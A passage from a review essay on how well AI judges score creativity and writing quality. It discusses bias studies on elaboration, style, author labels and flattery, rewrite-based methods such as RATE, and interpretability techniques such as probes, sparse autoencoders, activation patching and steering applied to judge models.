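All three scorers ranked ChatGPT-4o above both groups of students on the full answers. On the core ideas, they all ranked the more creative students first, although the difference in OCSAI's scores was not quite statistically significant. Domanti and colleagues conclude that the bias toward AI answers disappears once elaboration is controlled for.

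That conclusion depends on how they divided the students. Each scorer's ratings determined which students counted as more creative, so the OCSAI comparison is between the students OCSAI rated highest and all of ChatGPT's chats. Averaging the two halves is fairer. On the core ideas, the students then lead by 0.35 points with GPT-4o as the scorer, tie with ChatGPT-4o under CLAUS, and trail by 0.14 under OCSAI. This fits an earlier study by Arora and colleagues, in which OCSAI still scored AI answers higher after the same kind of split.

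GPT-4o's scores for ChatGPT's answers fell far more than its scores for the students' answers, which had less detail to remove. The two trained human raters scored only the full answers, so the effect of elaboration on their scores is unknown.

### Scrambled stories and inflated research ideas

Shuffling a story's words keeps its length and vocabulary the same but destroys the plot. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) used shuffling to check whether small AI judges could do their job at all. They tested 7-billion-parameter models from two open families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, at successive stages of training. These models are far smaller and older than current frontier systems. The judges compared intact stories with shuffled copies and passed if they preferred the intact version in at least 80% of comparisons.

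Every judge passed when asked which story was better. When asked which was more creative, the two base models passed, but every version trained further to act as an assistant failed. One Zephyr version chose the shuffled story 87% of the time, and some other versions mostly picked the story in a particular position. A judge that prefers scrambled words can't be relying on plot or character, even if its explanation mentions them. Perhaps the word "creative" led it to favor strangeness, but the test can't confirm that.

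*Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 600 research ideas from machine-learning conference papers and had DeepSeek-V3 write several versions of each. Some versions changed the style, making the idea wordier, grander, more confident or more insistent on its novelty. Others changed the substance by removing supporting content, adding a logical flaw or adding useful information.

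When two versions differed in substance, AI judges gave the stronger one a higher score only 50.4% of the time. When the weaker idea was written more persuasively and the stronger one plainly, the stronger one scored higher 55.4% of the time. Because ties count as failures, a judge that often gives both versions the same score could have figures near 50% and still do better than chance on the other pairs. Adding a module that identified the style of the text for the judge raised the two figures to 75.9% and 89.9%.

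Their measure of sensitivity to style is harder to interpret:

style bias = average of |(styled − plain) − (paraphrase − plain)|

The score for the plain version cancels out, leaving the average absolute difference between the styled version and an ordinary paraphrase. Comparing two rewrites is sensible because both have been through the same model. But taking absolute values stops differences in opposite directions from cancelling, so random variation looks like bias. If a judge's scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of half a point, the measured style bias will be about 0.56 even if style has no effect. The reported value was 0.566, falling to 0.501 with the module. Averaging the signed differences would show whether grand language raises scores.

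### Changing the author

Changing the author label is the cleanest edit because the text stays the same. *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) used 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one small incident in 99 styles. GPT-4 wrote its own version of each passage. Then 556 people and 13 language models chose which version better matched the named style, with no author labels, true labels or swapped labels.

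| Judges | Chose AI text, no labels | Chose AI text, true labels | Chose AI text, swapped labels | Effect of swapping true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| Language models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |

All 13 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Llama 4 Maverick, were more sensitive to the labels than people were. The labels' effect on the models was about the same size with the neutral labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", so Queneau's fame doesn't explain it.

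One exercise was to tell the story without the letter *e*, but GPT-4's version used it nine times. When the labels were swapped so that this version appeared to be written by a human, the models' preference for it rose from 29% to 64%, while people's fell from 39% to 18%. Each figure is based on fewer than 40 choices. Still, the models seem to have applied an easily checked rule less strictly, and GPT-4o mini even praised the text for omitting the letter.

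The task was to judge fidelity to a style, not creativity. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, found that people also devalue creative writing they believe is AI-generated. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* reports that the evidence comes from 16 experiments with 27,000 participants.

A judge can give a story a lower score when it is labeled as AI-written and still prefer AI prose, because the label and the prose are separate features. In Tutone and colleagues' study, Llama scored unlabeled stories and preferred the AI-written ones, though people saw little difference.

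op ‘t Hof, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of (Dis)similarities Between the Creator and the Assessor*, varied the actual author. Chinese students, students at a Dutch university, the Chinese chatbot Kimi and ChatGPT 3.5 each supplied four stories. New assessors of the same four types rated all 16 stories from 1 to 6. There were 30 assessors of each type, with each separate chat counting as one AI assessor.

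The students rated human stories as more original than AI stories, while the chatbots showed no preference. The chatbots rated AI stories as more appropriate, defined as fitting and valuable in context, while the students showed no preference. Assessors from both cultures found the stories from China more original, but each group found stories from its own culture more appropriate. The chatbots also distinguished less between originality and appropriateness. Their creativity ratings rose strongly with appropriateness, while the Chinese students' ratings barely rose and the Dutch university students' ratings fell.

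These results are much weaker evidence of reliance than those of the label experiment. Different authors wrote different stories, so any feature could have caused the preferences. With only four stories per type of author, a couple of good ones from the Chinese students could explain why everyone rated stories from China as more original. Thirty chats with one model are also repeated readings rather than 30 independent opinions. ChatGPT wrote the first draft of every translation, so many assessors read human stories that a language model had already processed.

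### How edits go wrong

An edit meant to change one feature usually changes others. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of lengthening an answer about exercise. The short version says that exercise helps the heart and muscles and reduces stress. The long version adds jogging, cycling, a 30-minute daily minimum and cortisol. These additions also make the answer more specific and more technical, so if a judge prefers it, length may not be the reason.

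In creative work, detail is often part of the idea. One AI answer in Arora and colleagues' study was a "Portable Zen Garden", made by filling a shoe with sand and adding pebbles and a rake made of toothpicks. A rater who scores the core idea, which is only the first three words, lower than the full answer might be penalizing brevity, or might no longer see what makes the idea clever. Similarly, one of Ji and colleagues' supposedly stylistic edits emphasized an idea's practical value, although usefulness is part of the standard definition of creativity.

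Edits can also damage the text. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to make Zephyr's stories less predictable to test whether judges preferred predictable writing. The methods that worked also produced broken stories, and too few sound ones remained for a clean comparison. If the researchers had used the broken stories, low scores caused by nonsense would have looked like a penalty for novelty.

Finally, a language model that rewrites a response introduces its own style. It may correct spelling, smooth the rhythm or add a phrase it often uses. If the AI judge is biased toward that style, every rewritten version will score higher, including one that was only meant to be shorter.

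### Comparing a rewrite with its own rewrite

Reber and colleagues' method, RATE, deals with the rewriter's style by rewriting every response twice. To measure the effect of detail, a researcher would do the following:

1. Take an answer that has a lot of detail.
2. Have a language model remove the detail and change nothing else.
3. Have the same model put detail back into the shortened version.
4. Score the two rewrites and subtract the score of the short one from the score of the detailed one.
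5. For answers that start out terse, add detail first and then remove it.
6. Average the differences over all the answers.

The original answer isn't used in the subtraction. Suppose its idea is worth *a* points, its detail is worth *d*, and the rewriter's polish adds *p*. The three versions then score

original = a + d

first rewrite = a + p

second rewrite = a + d + p.

Subtracting the first rewrite's score from the second's gives *d*. Subtracting it from the original's score gives *d* − *p*, which is wrong unless polish has no effect.

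Reber and colleagues used movie reviews to test whether rewriting a response can isolate one feature's effect on its reward. They chose a feature that shouldn't matter, whether the review starts with a vowel, and added typos only to the reviews that did. One such review received a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and fixed the typos without being asked, which raised the reward to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote that version to start with a vowel, the reward stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites, as RATE does, gives the correct answer of zero. Across the whole dataset, RATE's estimate stayed near zero however many typos the researchers added, while the error from using a single rewrite grew.

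On real reward models, RATE found much smaller effects of length than a simple comparison of long and short responses did. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported "length bias" may come mainly from such comparisons. This is another reason to be cautious about the regressions on short stories, in which AI judges gave a large weight to the number of different words.

The method assumes that the rewriter's unwanted changes are the same on average in both directions, and that their effect on the score adds to the effect of the feature. Fixing typos probably satisfies the first assumption, but elaborating a creative idea may not. A model can shorten the Zen garden response by deleting the toothpick rake, but to add detail back it has to invent something, which may be better or worse than the original. The second assumption fails if polish helps a rare idea more than a common one. Researchers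 still need to read the rewrites, preferably with experts who can say whether the rewrite kept the original idea.

### Giving experts and AI judges the same edits

An AI judge and human experts should score the same edited pairs to test whether they rely on the same features. The original responses should come from people of varied ability, and each feature, such as length, polish, emotional tone or rarity of the idea, would need its own set of edits. Language models could make the simple edits in both directions, as in RATE. Human writers would have to make others, such as replacing the twist in the story about the couple on a cruise with an ordinary ending.

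No expert should see both versions of a response, because the comparison would reveal what had changed. The AI judge should score each version in a separate call. For each feature, the researcher would then calculate

gap = effect on the AI judge's scores − effect on the experts' scores.

A gap near zero, with a small margin of error, would mean the feature affects both judges' scores equally on average. If the gap varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 1 point, 100 pairs give a 95% margin of about 0.2. Testing five features would then take 1,000 expert ratings, or 50 each from 20 experts. That is a lot of work but realistic, since each of the two experts in Ismayilzada and colleagues' study rated 431 stories.

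No published study appears to have done this for creative work with experts as the human judges. Several have done part of it.

| Study | What changed | Human judges of the edited versions | What they judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | A sentence about a product's context | 1,195 people from Prolific | Creativity |
| Haverals and Martin | The author label | 556 people, not described as experts | Match to a literary style |
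| Bharadwaj and colleagues | Length, lists, jargon, flattery, vagueness | Mostly Prolific workers | Which answer was better |
| Domanti and colleagues | Elaboration | None | Originality |

Lyu and colleagues' experiment is the closest in subject, but it tested only context, and its participants were members of the public. In *Penalizing Transparency?*, Cheong, Guo and colleagues (2025) also used both human and AI raters. They varied the author's race and gender and whether the author disclosed using AI, but they studied perceived writing quality.

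Bharadwaj and colleagues came closest to the full design, but they used general questions instead of creative tasks. They made response pairs for five features using double rewrites, and collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs per feature. The AI judges were four reward models and three general-purpose models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) that have since been superseded.

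The results differed sharply between features, which a single agreement figure would have hidden. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on about 15% of the pairs that tested list formatting, but on more than half of those that tested jargon or vagueness. The general-purpose models chose the more flattering answer 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured how often people and a model made different choices on the same pair, because even matching percentages would not have shown that they agreed on individual pairs. If each chose the longer answer in half the pairs, they could have chosen it in the same half or in opposite halves.

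For creativity, the easiest next step would be to have trained raters score the core ideas that Domanti and colleagues have already extracted. The raters would need a finer scale or direct comparisons between answers, because the original raters gave nearly every answer the same score, which left little room for an edit to change the score.

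## Looking inside the model while it scores

Editing a response shows whether a feature affects the score, but not how the model computes that score. When a model's parameters are public, researchers can record every intermediate value it computes while scoring, and can change some of those values to see whether the score changes. Nobody can do this with a human expert. Outside researchers can't do it with closed models either, so the models in these studies are mostly small, and some are several generations old.

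### How a score takes shape

The prompt for an AI judge contains instructions, the response and a cue such as "Originality:". The model splits this text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each one into a vector of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, usually several dozen. Each layer adds two things to the vector at every position:

new state = old state + attention term + feed-forward term

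The attention term brings in information from other positions, and the feed-forward term transforms the information already at the current position. Researchers call the running vector at each position the residual stream.

A position can draw only on the positions before it. Anything in the response that affects the score therefore has to reach the last position of the prompt, where the model converts the final state into a probability for every possible next token. To get a score on a scale from 1 to 5, researchers often use the probabilities of those five digits:

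expected score = Σ s × P(s)

If a model gives a probability of .2 to a score of 3, .5 to a 4 and .3 to a 5, the expected score is 4.1.

Vasava and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, examined how deep in the network the score appears. They used Themis and Prometheus, two small 32-layer models that other researchers had fine-tuned as judges, to rate news summaries with planted errors. They converted the state after each layer into token probabilities, as if it were the final layer's state. In Themis, the five possible ratings had almost no probability until about layer 22, and the rating emerged sharply around layer 26. In Prometheus, it emerged sharply at layer 25. The judgment may begin to form much earlier, because a middle layer can hold it in a form that this conversion doesn't pick up.

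### Attention weights

For each position, the attention step computes a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones:

weight on position j = exp(q · kⱼ ÷ √d) ÷ Σᵢ exp(q · kᵢ ÷ √d)

Here q is a vector computed from the current position, kⱼ is a vector computed from position j, and d is the number of entries in each. The weights add up to 1 and determine how much each position contributes to the attention term. Even if most of the weight falls on the words "lock screen", the score may not depend on them.

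In 2019, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace disputed such readings in *Attention is not Explanation*. They tested small networks on tasks such as classifying the sentiment of reviews. The attention weights agreed only weakly with other measures of each word's importance, and they could often substitute very different weights while barely changing the prediction.

Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had constructed the substitute weights separately for each text rather than taking them from a trained model. They also argued that an explanation can be valid without being the only possible one. But in their own tests, giving every word the same weight worked about as well as learned attention on some datasets, so the learned weights could hardly explain the predictions there.

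Attention weights are even harder to interpret in current language models. The networks in the 2019 dispute had a single attention layer, while Themis has 1,024 attention heads, each with its own weights. By the middle layers, the state at the word "screen" also contains information from the words before it, so a large weight on that position may reflect those earlier words rather than "screen" itself.

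Removing an attention head gives stronger evidence than looking at its weights. Vasava and Jiang set each head's output to zero in turn and measured how the rating changed. In Themis, the heads that affected the rating were concentrated in layers 10 and 11. Some pushed the rating toward the damaged summary's rating, and others pushed it back toward the intact summary's.

### Probes

A probe is a simple model trained to predict a property of the response from the judge's recorded states. For a property such as rarity, it might be a linear regression:

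predicted rarity = w · h + b

Here h is the state, and w and b are fitted to responses whose rarity is known. If the probe works on new responses, the states contain information about rarity, but the model may not use it when scoring.

The AI judge in the earlier example computes its score as 0.1 × rarity + 0.9 × detail. If its final state holds each feature as a separate number, a probe could recover rarity perfectly, although rarity hardly affects the score. The probe would do just as well if the weight on rarity were zero.

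A probe can also succeed when the model's states don't encode the property. If the states encoded only detail, and detail correlated with rarity at .8, the predictions of a probe trained to predict rarity would still correlate with rarity at .8.

### Sparse autoencoders

A researcher has to choose in advance what a probe should look for. A sparse autoencoder instead tries to split the state into separate parts without labels. This is necessary because a model represents more properties than its state has numbers, so a single number usually contributes to several unrelated ones. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) gives the two standard equations:

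encoding: z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

decoding: ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder turns the state h into a much longer list of activities, z, and the function f helps set most of them to zero. The decoder uses the few remaining activities to produce ĥ, an approximation of h. Training adjusts the matrices W_enc and W_dec and the constants b_enc and b_dec to make ĥ close to h while keeping few units active.

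Each column of W_dec is a direction in the model's state. If only units 12 and 40 are active, with activities of 3 and 0.5, then

ĥ = 3w₁₂ + 0.5w₄₀ + b_dec.

The autoencoders in this section work on the judge's internal states while it scores, whereas those in HypotheSAEs worked on embeddings of the texts. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes how researchers interpret a unit, either by finding the inputs that activate it most or by changing the model's state along the unit's direction. Only the second method tests whether the unit affects the output.

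### Activation patching

Activation patching is the internal counterpart of editing a response. A researcher runs the judge on two versions of a text, such as an intact summary and one with an error, and saves the states from the intact run. The researcher then reruns the damaged version with one of its states replaced by the corresponding saved one. Vasava and Jiang measure the result as

effect = (X_patched − X_damaged) ÷ (X_intact − X_damaged),

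where X is the expected score or a related output. If the intact summary scores 4.2, the damaged one 2.7 and the patched run 3.9, the effect is 1.2 ÷ 1.5 = .80. That state is then enough to restore 80% of the lost score.

Their summaries contained eight kinds of error, from misspellings to swapped names. Early feed-forward layers responded at the changed word. In Themis, attention carried information about the error to the last position at around layers 13 to 15, and later feed-forward layers turned it into a rating. Themis gave its lowest ratings to summaries with swapped names or reversed meanings and its highest to those with the wrong tense. But the researchers kept only pairs in which the error had changed the rating, so the results don't cover errors the judges missed.

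Patching can't separate the effects of features that change together between the two versions. If one answer is both longer and more polished than the other, the patched state may carry the effect of length or of polish. According to *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), patching results also depend on the choice of prompts, how much of the network is replaced at once, and how the change in output is measured.

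In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) used a related method to explain why a model's 1-to-5 ratings can contradict its yes-or-no answers. They traced the connections behind ratings in five open models on five tasks, including grammar, restaurant reviews and comparisons of chatbot answers. In 21 of the 25 model-task combinations, restoring at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of the difference between two ratings. Both answer formats relied on a shared set of components in the middle and later layers, then on different components near the output. An AI judge's disagreement with experts could therefore arise partly when the model converts its judgment into a number.

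Researchers can also intervene by steering, which means adding a vector to the model's internal state instead of copying in a state from another run. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) reports that steering can control biases in AI judges. But a successful intervention doesn't identify a unique direction for a bias or a quality. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that if adding v changes the output and adding u doesn't, then adding v + u has about the same effect as adding v. Infinitely many vectors can therefore produce about the same result.

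### Summary judges whose states predict experts better than their scores do

The clearest example of a judge encoding information that its score leaves out comes from news summaries. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 27B rate 1,600 summaries that 16 older systems had written for 100 articles. The models rated coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance, with a separate prompt for each. Three people with a background in summarization research had rated the same qualities, and the study used the median of their ratings as the standard.

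The researchers recorded each model's state at the last position of the prompt, at layer 53 of 62 in Gemma and layer 53 of 64 in Qwen, and passed it through existing sparse autoencoders. Gemma's autoencoder had 16,384 units, but only about 45 were active for a typical prompt, and no more than 152 were ever active for any one quality.

To find the units that tracked the experts' ratings, Haldar and colleagues divided 1,280 training summaries into those rated 4 or 5 and those rated 1 to 3. For each unit, they compared two proportions: p, the share of the summaries activating it that had high ratings, and π, the share of all training summaries that did. The size of the difference is

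h = 2(arcsin √p − arcsin √π),

where h is now Cohen's effect size, not the state. They selected a unit if h was above .2 or below −.2 and Fisher's exact test was significant at the 5% level. For coherence, 49% of the training summaries had high ratings. A unit active on 60 summaries, 40 of them highly rated, would have an h of about .37 and pass both tests.

This procedure selected between 42 units (for fluency) and 87 (for consistency) in Gemma, and between 44 and 75 in Qwen. When the researchers shuffled the expert ratings, the procedure selected only about 2 to 6 units on average, so the original selections probably include few chance matches.

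They then trained probes on the selected units and tested them on the other 320 summaries. A probe also learns how experts use the scale, so they trained a second predictor on only the judge's probabilities for the five ratings. The table shows agreement with the experts as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

| Quality | Gemma: reported score | Gemma: refitted output | Gemma: probe | Qwen: reported score | Qwen: refitted output | Qwen: probe |
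|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | .50 | .51 | .68 | .59 | .52 | .68 |
| Consistency | .64 | .54 | .56 | .53 | .57 | .69 |
| Fluency | −.42 | .38 | .56 | −.11 | .39 | .60 |
| Relevance | .48 | .41 | .54 | .52 | .36 | .59 |

The probes agreed with the experts better than the reported scores did in seven of the eight cases, though both margins for relevance are small enough to be chance. The largest gain was for Gemma on fluency, where agreement rose from −.42 to .56, about the same as one expert's agreement with the median of the other two (.57).

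Most of the fluency gain comes from correcting the scale. The experts' median rating was 5 for 86% of the summaries, while Gemma usually gave lower scores. Refitting its output raised agreement to .38, which accounts for about four fifths of the total improvement. Gemma's scores before rounding had a modest positive rank correlation with the experts' ratings (τ = .25), so it had not ranked the summaries backwards.

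The fluency scores may have been low because the summaries were all in lowercase. The rubric penalized formatting problems, but the experts ignored the lowercase. A flaw shared by every summary lowers the average score without changing the ranking, like lowering the constant b₀ in the lens model. The remaining gain from .38 to .56 is better evidence that Gemma's states contained information about fluency that its output didn't.

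The selected units also differed between qualities. When Haldar and colleagues selected units for the same quality on two halves of Gemma's training data, the overlap averaged 86%, compared with 62% for different qualities. They conclude that the judge represents the criteria separately. But the experts' ratings also differed between qualities, so the method could have selected different units even if the judge's states had been identical under all four prompts. So the overlap figures show that the states can distinguish the qualities, but not that the judge applied each criterion separately.

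The researchers looked for units that matched the experts' ratings, not units that influenced the judge's scores, which limits what the study can show about whether the judge relies on those units. They never changed a unit to see whether the score changed, and they describe their evidence as correlational. If a probe predicts the experts' ratings better than the judge's score does, some of the information the probe uses probably isn't reaching the score.

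Summaries of the same article, or by the same system, could also appear in both the training and test sets. Differences between systems explained up to 31% of the variation in expert ratings, so a probe could have predicted quality partly by picking up on a system's style. A predictor based on 13 surface features, such as length and capitalization, reached only .14 at best. This rules out the simplest clues, but a probe could still have relied on subtler ones.

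The units are also hard to interpret. Of the 140 distinct units selected for Gemma, 113 had automatic labels on Neuronpedia, a public database of such units. The largest recognizable groups concerned numbers (36 units) and computer code (21). Units related to numbers are expected just before a model outputs a rating, but the labels don't explain what made a summary coherent. The autoencoders also didn't improve prediction much, since probes on Gemma's full state did about as well.

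### Representation and readout

*Represented but misread* adds the causal tests that the summary study lacked. In it, Jochen Laubrock splits the judge's side of the lens model into encoding, where the model builds a representation of the text, and readout, where it turns that representation into an answer. He asks which of the two changes during post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant.

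The experiments used six open base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, from the Gemma 3, Qwen3, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus families, along with their post-trained versions. In the main task, the models judged whether a person or an AI had written German chat messages, newspaper passages and textbook summaries. They also judged whether statements were true, including negated ones such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." A third task, on fake hotel reviews, gave less conclusive results.

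Laubrock measured how well each model's probabilities separated the two kinds of text:

d′ = √2 × z(AUC)

The AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random AI text as more AI-like than a random human one, and z converts that probability to standard deviations on a normal curve. A d′ of 0 means the model does no better than chance, and a negative d′ means it ranks the human text as more AI-like more often than not.

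Probes on the models' internal states separated AI from human texts well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for the chats and 2.66 for the newspaper passages, but the models' own answers were often near chance or worse. After post-training, Qwen3 had a d′ of −1.01 on the newspaper passages, so it ranked the human text as more AI-like about three times out of four. Post-training lowered d′ by .34 on average across the model families.

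Simple classifiers based on word frequencies did as well as the probes or better. The information was therefore in the words of the text, and the probes may not have found anything the model had worked out. The same would apply to a probe that predicted creativity ratings from a model's states, because the number of different words in a story already predicts those ratings fairly well.

Post-training had the opposite effect for negated statements. Probes identified the true statements perfectly in all six base models, but the Apertus base model's answers had a d′ of −.88, and the OLMo 2 base model's answers had a d′ of only .80. Supervised fine-tuning, the stage of post-training in which a model imitates example answers, raised d′ to 4.54 (the maximum) for Apertus and 3.36 for OLMo 2.

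Laubrock swapped internal states between a model's base and post-trained versions to locate the changes, using two models for authorship and four for negated statements. On the textbook summaries, fine-tuning lowered Apertus's d′ from .43 to −.04. At layer 16 of 32, giving the fine-tuned model the base model's states for the words of the text left d′ at −.11, while giving it the base model's states for the question that followed the text raised d′ to .41, almost the original level. So by the middle of the network, the change was in the states that carried information from the text to the answer.

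In the lower layers, however, the states for the text itself carried part of the change in Apertus and, for negated statements in OLMo 2, up to 82% of the improvement at layer 12. Laubrock also joined the lower layers of one version to the upper layers of the other. This showed that weights in the early layers could carry the change on the textbook summaries, but some of the combined models did better or worse than both originals. The evidence supports the view that post-training mainly changes readout, but in some cases it also changed the representation.

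A training experiment tested the cause more directly. Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without about 2,000 correctly labeled judgments of whether a human or an AI had written a news text. On new news texts from the same source, d′ was 4.28 with the judgments and −.30 without them. On the chats, d′ with the judgments was −.58, because some of the features that marked AI writing in the news marked human writing in the chats. The fine-tuned models' answers to individual chats correlated at .68 with the output of a probe that Laubrock had trained on the original base model to recognize AI-written news.

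A creativity scorer could likewise learn from its training task to rely on detail, even if its states also contained information about rarity. But the result may not carry over, because creativity, unlike authorship and truth, has no correct answer. The models also gave nearly all texts the same answer in many conditions, so d′ reflects small differences in probability more than different verdicts.

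### Is there one axis for every judgment?

A judge might also have a general sense of good and bad that affects every rating it gives. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, looked for one in eight models, all now old, and studied Qwen2.5-14B most closely. They asked it to support or oppose 175 statements about social values and found the direction along which its internal states varied most. This direction explained 26% of the variation, and position along it correlated at .89 with the model's decisions.

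The researchers then steered the model by adding a multiple of the axis to its states. This shifted the model's ratings of whether news headlines were positive or negative, and its choices between words such as "correct" and "incorrect", but not between "apple" and "banana". The axis also correlated almost perfectly (*r* = .995) with one that separated true from false statements about the order of letters. This is less striking than it looks, because true and false statements formed two groups, and any two axes that separate the same two groups will correlate highly.

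A shared axis could explain why models' facet ratings merged with originality in Laverghetta and colleagues' study once the prompt included examples. If ratings of cleverness and remoteness both depended heavily on general approval, they would rise and fall together. But Lu and colleagues don't report asking a model to rate the same item on several criteria, and they say aesthetic judgments remain untested. Steering could also move every rating in the same direction even if the model used separate criteria, because the rest of the model's internal state could still hold the differences between them.

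The summary judges' scores are evidence that they don't completely merge the qualities they rate. The average agreement between a judge's scores for two different qualities was .10 for Gemma and .06 for Qwen, close to the experts' .05 and far below the crowd workers' .45. But neither model related the qualities to one another as the experts did. Gemma's coherence and fluency scores agreed at .53, compared with −.17 for the experts.

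Lu and colleagues also found that steering changed the reasoning a model wrote before its answer. When they steered a model toward the false claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet, it wrote that "i" comes before "h". So a model's verdict can shape the reasoning it writes beforehand, although steering is artificial and doesn't show how often this happens normally.

### What a study of creativity scoring would need

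Searches of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no study that looked inside a model while it scored creativity. The closest work is about producing creative answers. *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (2025) trained probes to recognize creative answers. *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* (2026) derived a "creativity direction" from short stories and used it to steer models on other tasks.

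A direction that makes a model write more creatively may be unrelated to how it scores other people's work, and may not even transfer between creative tasks. In *CreativityNeuro* (2026), steering models' states helped on a test of naming unrelated words but did not reliably improve their answers to the alternative uses task. Changing the models' weights worked better, raising originality on that task by an average of .36 standard deviations across six models.

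A study of scoring would start with responses that several experts had rated for overall creativity. It would also need separate ratings of uncommonness, remoteness and cleverness, preferably from different experts, to reduce halo effects. Laverghetta and colleagues' data provide only some of these ratings, because the engineers didn't rate the three facets. The responses should include terse and detailed versions of both common and rare ideas, so that a probe for rarity can't succeed by measuring length.

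An open model would then score each response for overall creativity only, while the researchers recorded the model's internal states. Probes or autoencoder units would suggest where each facet is represented. To keep a probe from scoring well just by recognizing a person or a topic, the researchers should keep all responses by the same person, and ideally all those to the same problem, together in either the training set or the test set.

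The next step would be to remove each facet from the states and see whether the scores change. If u is a vector of length 1 that points in the direction of cleverness, the edited state is

h′ = h − (h · u)u.

If removing the cleverness direction changes the scores much more than removing random directions of similar importance, the scores probably depend on something along that direction. The researchers could check what that is by patching the model's internal states between two versions of a response, such as the story about the couple on a cruise with and without its twist. If removing the direction doesn't change the scores, the model may hold information about cleverness without using it, or it may have a second copy of that information elsewhere.

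These tests would cover only the AI judge, so researchers would still need experts to score both versions of the story.
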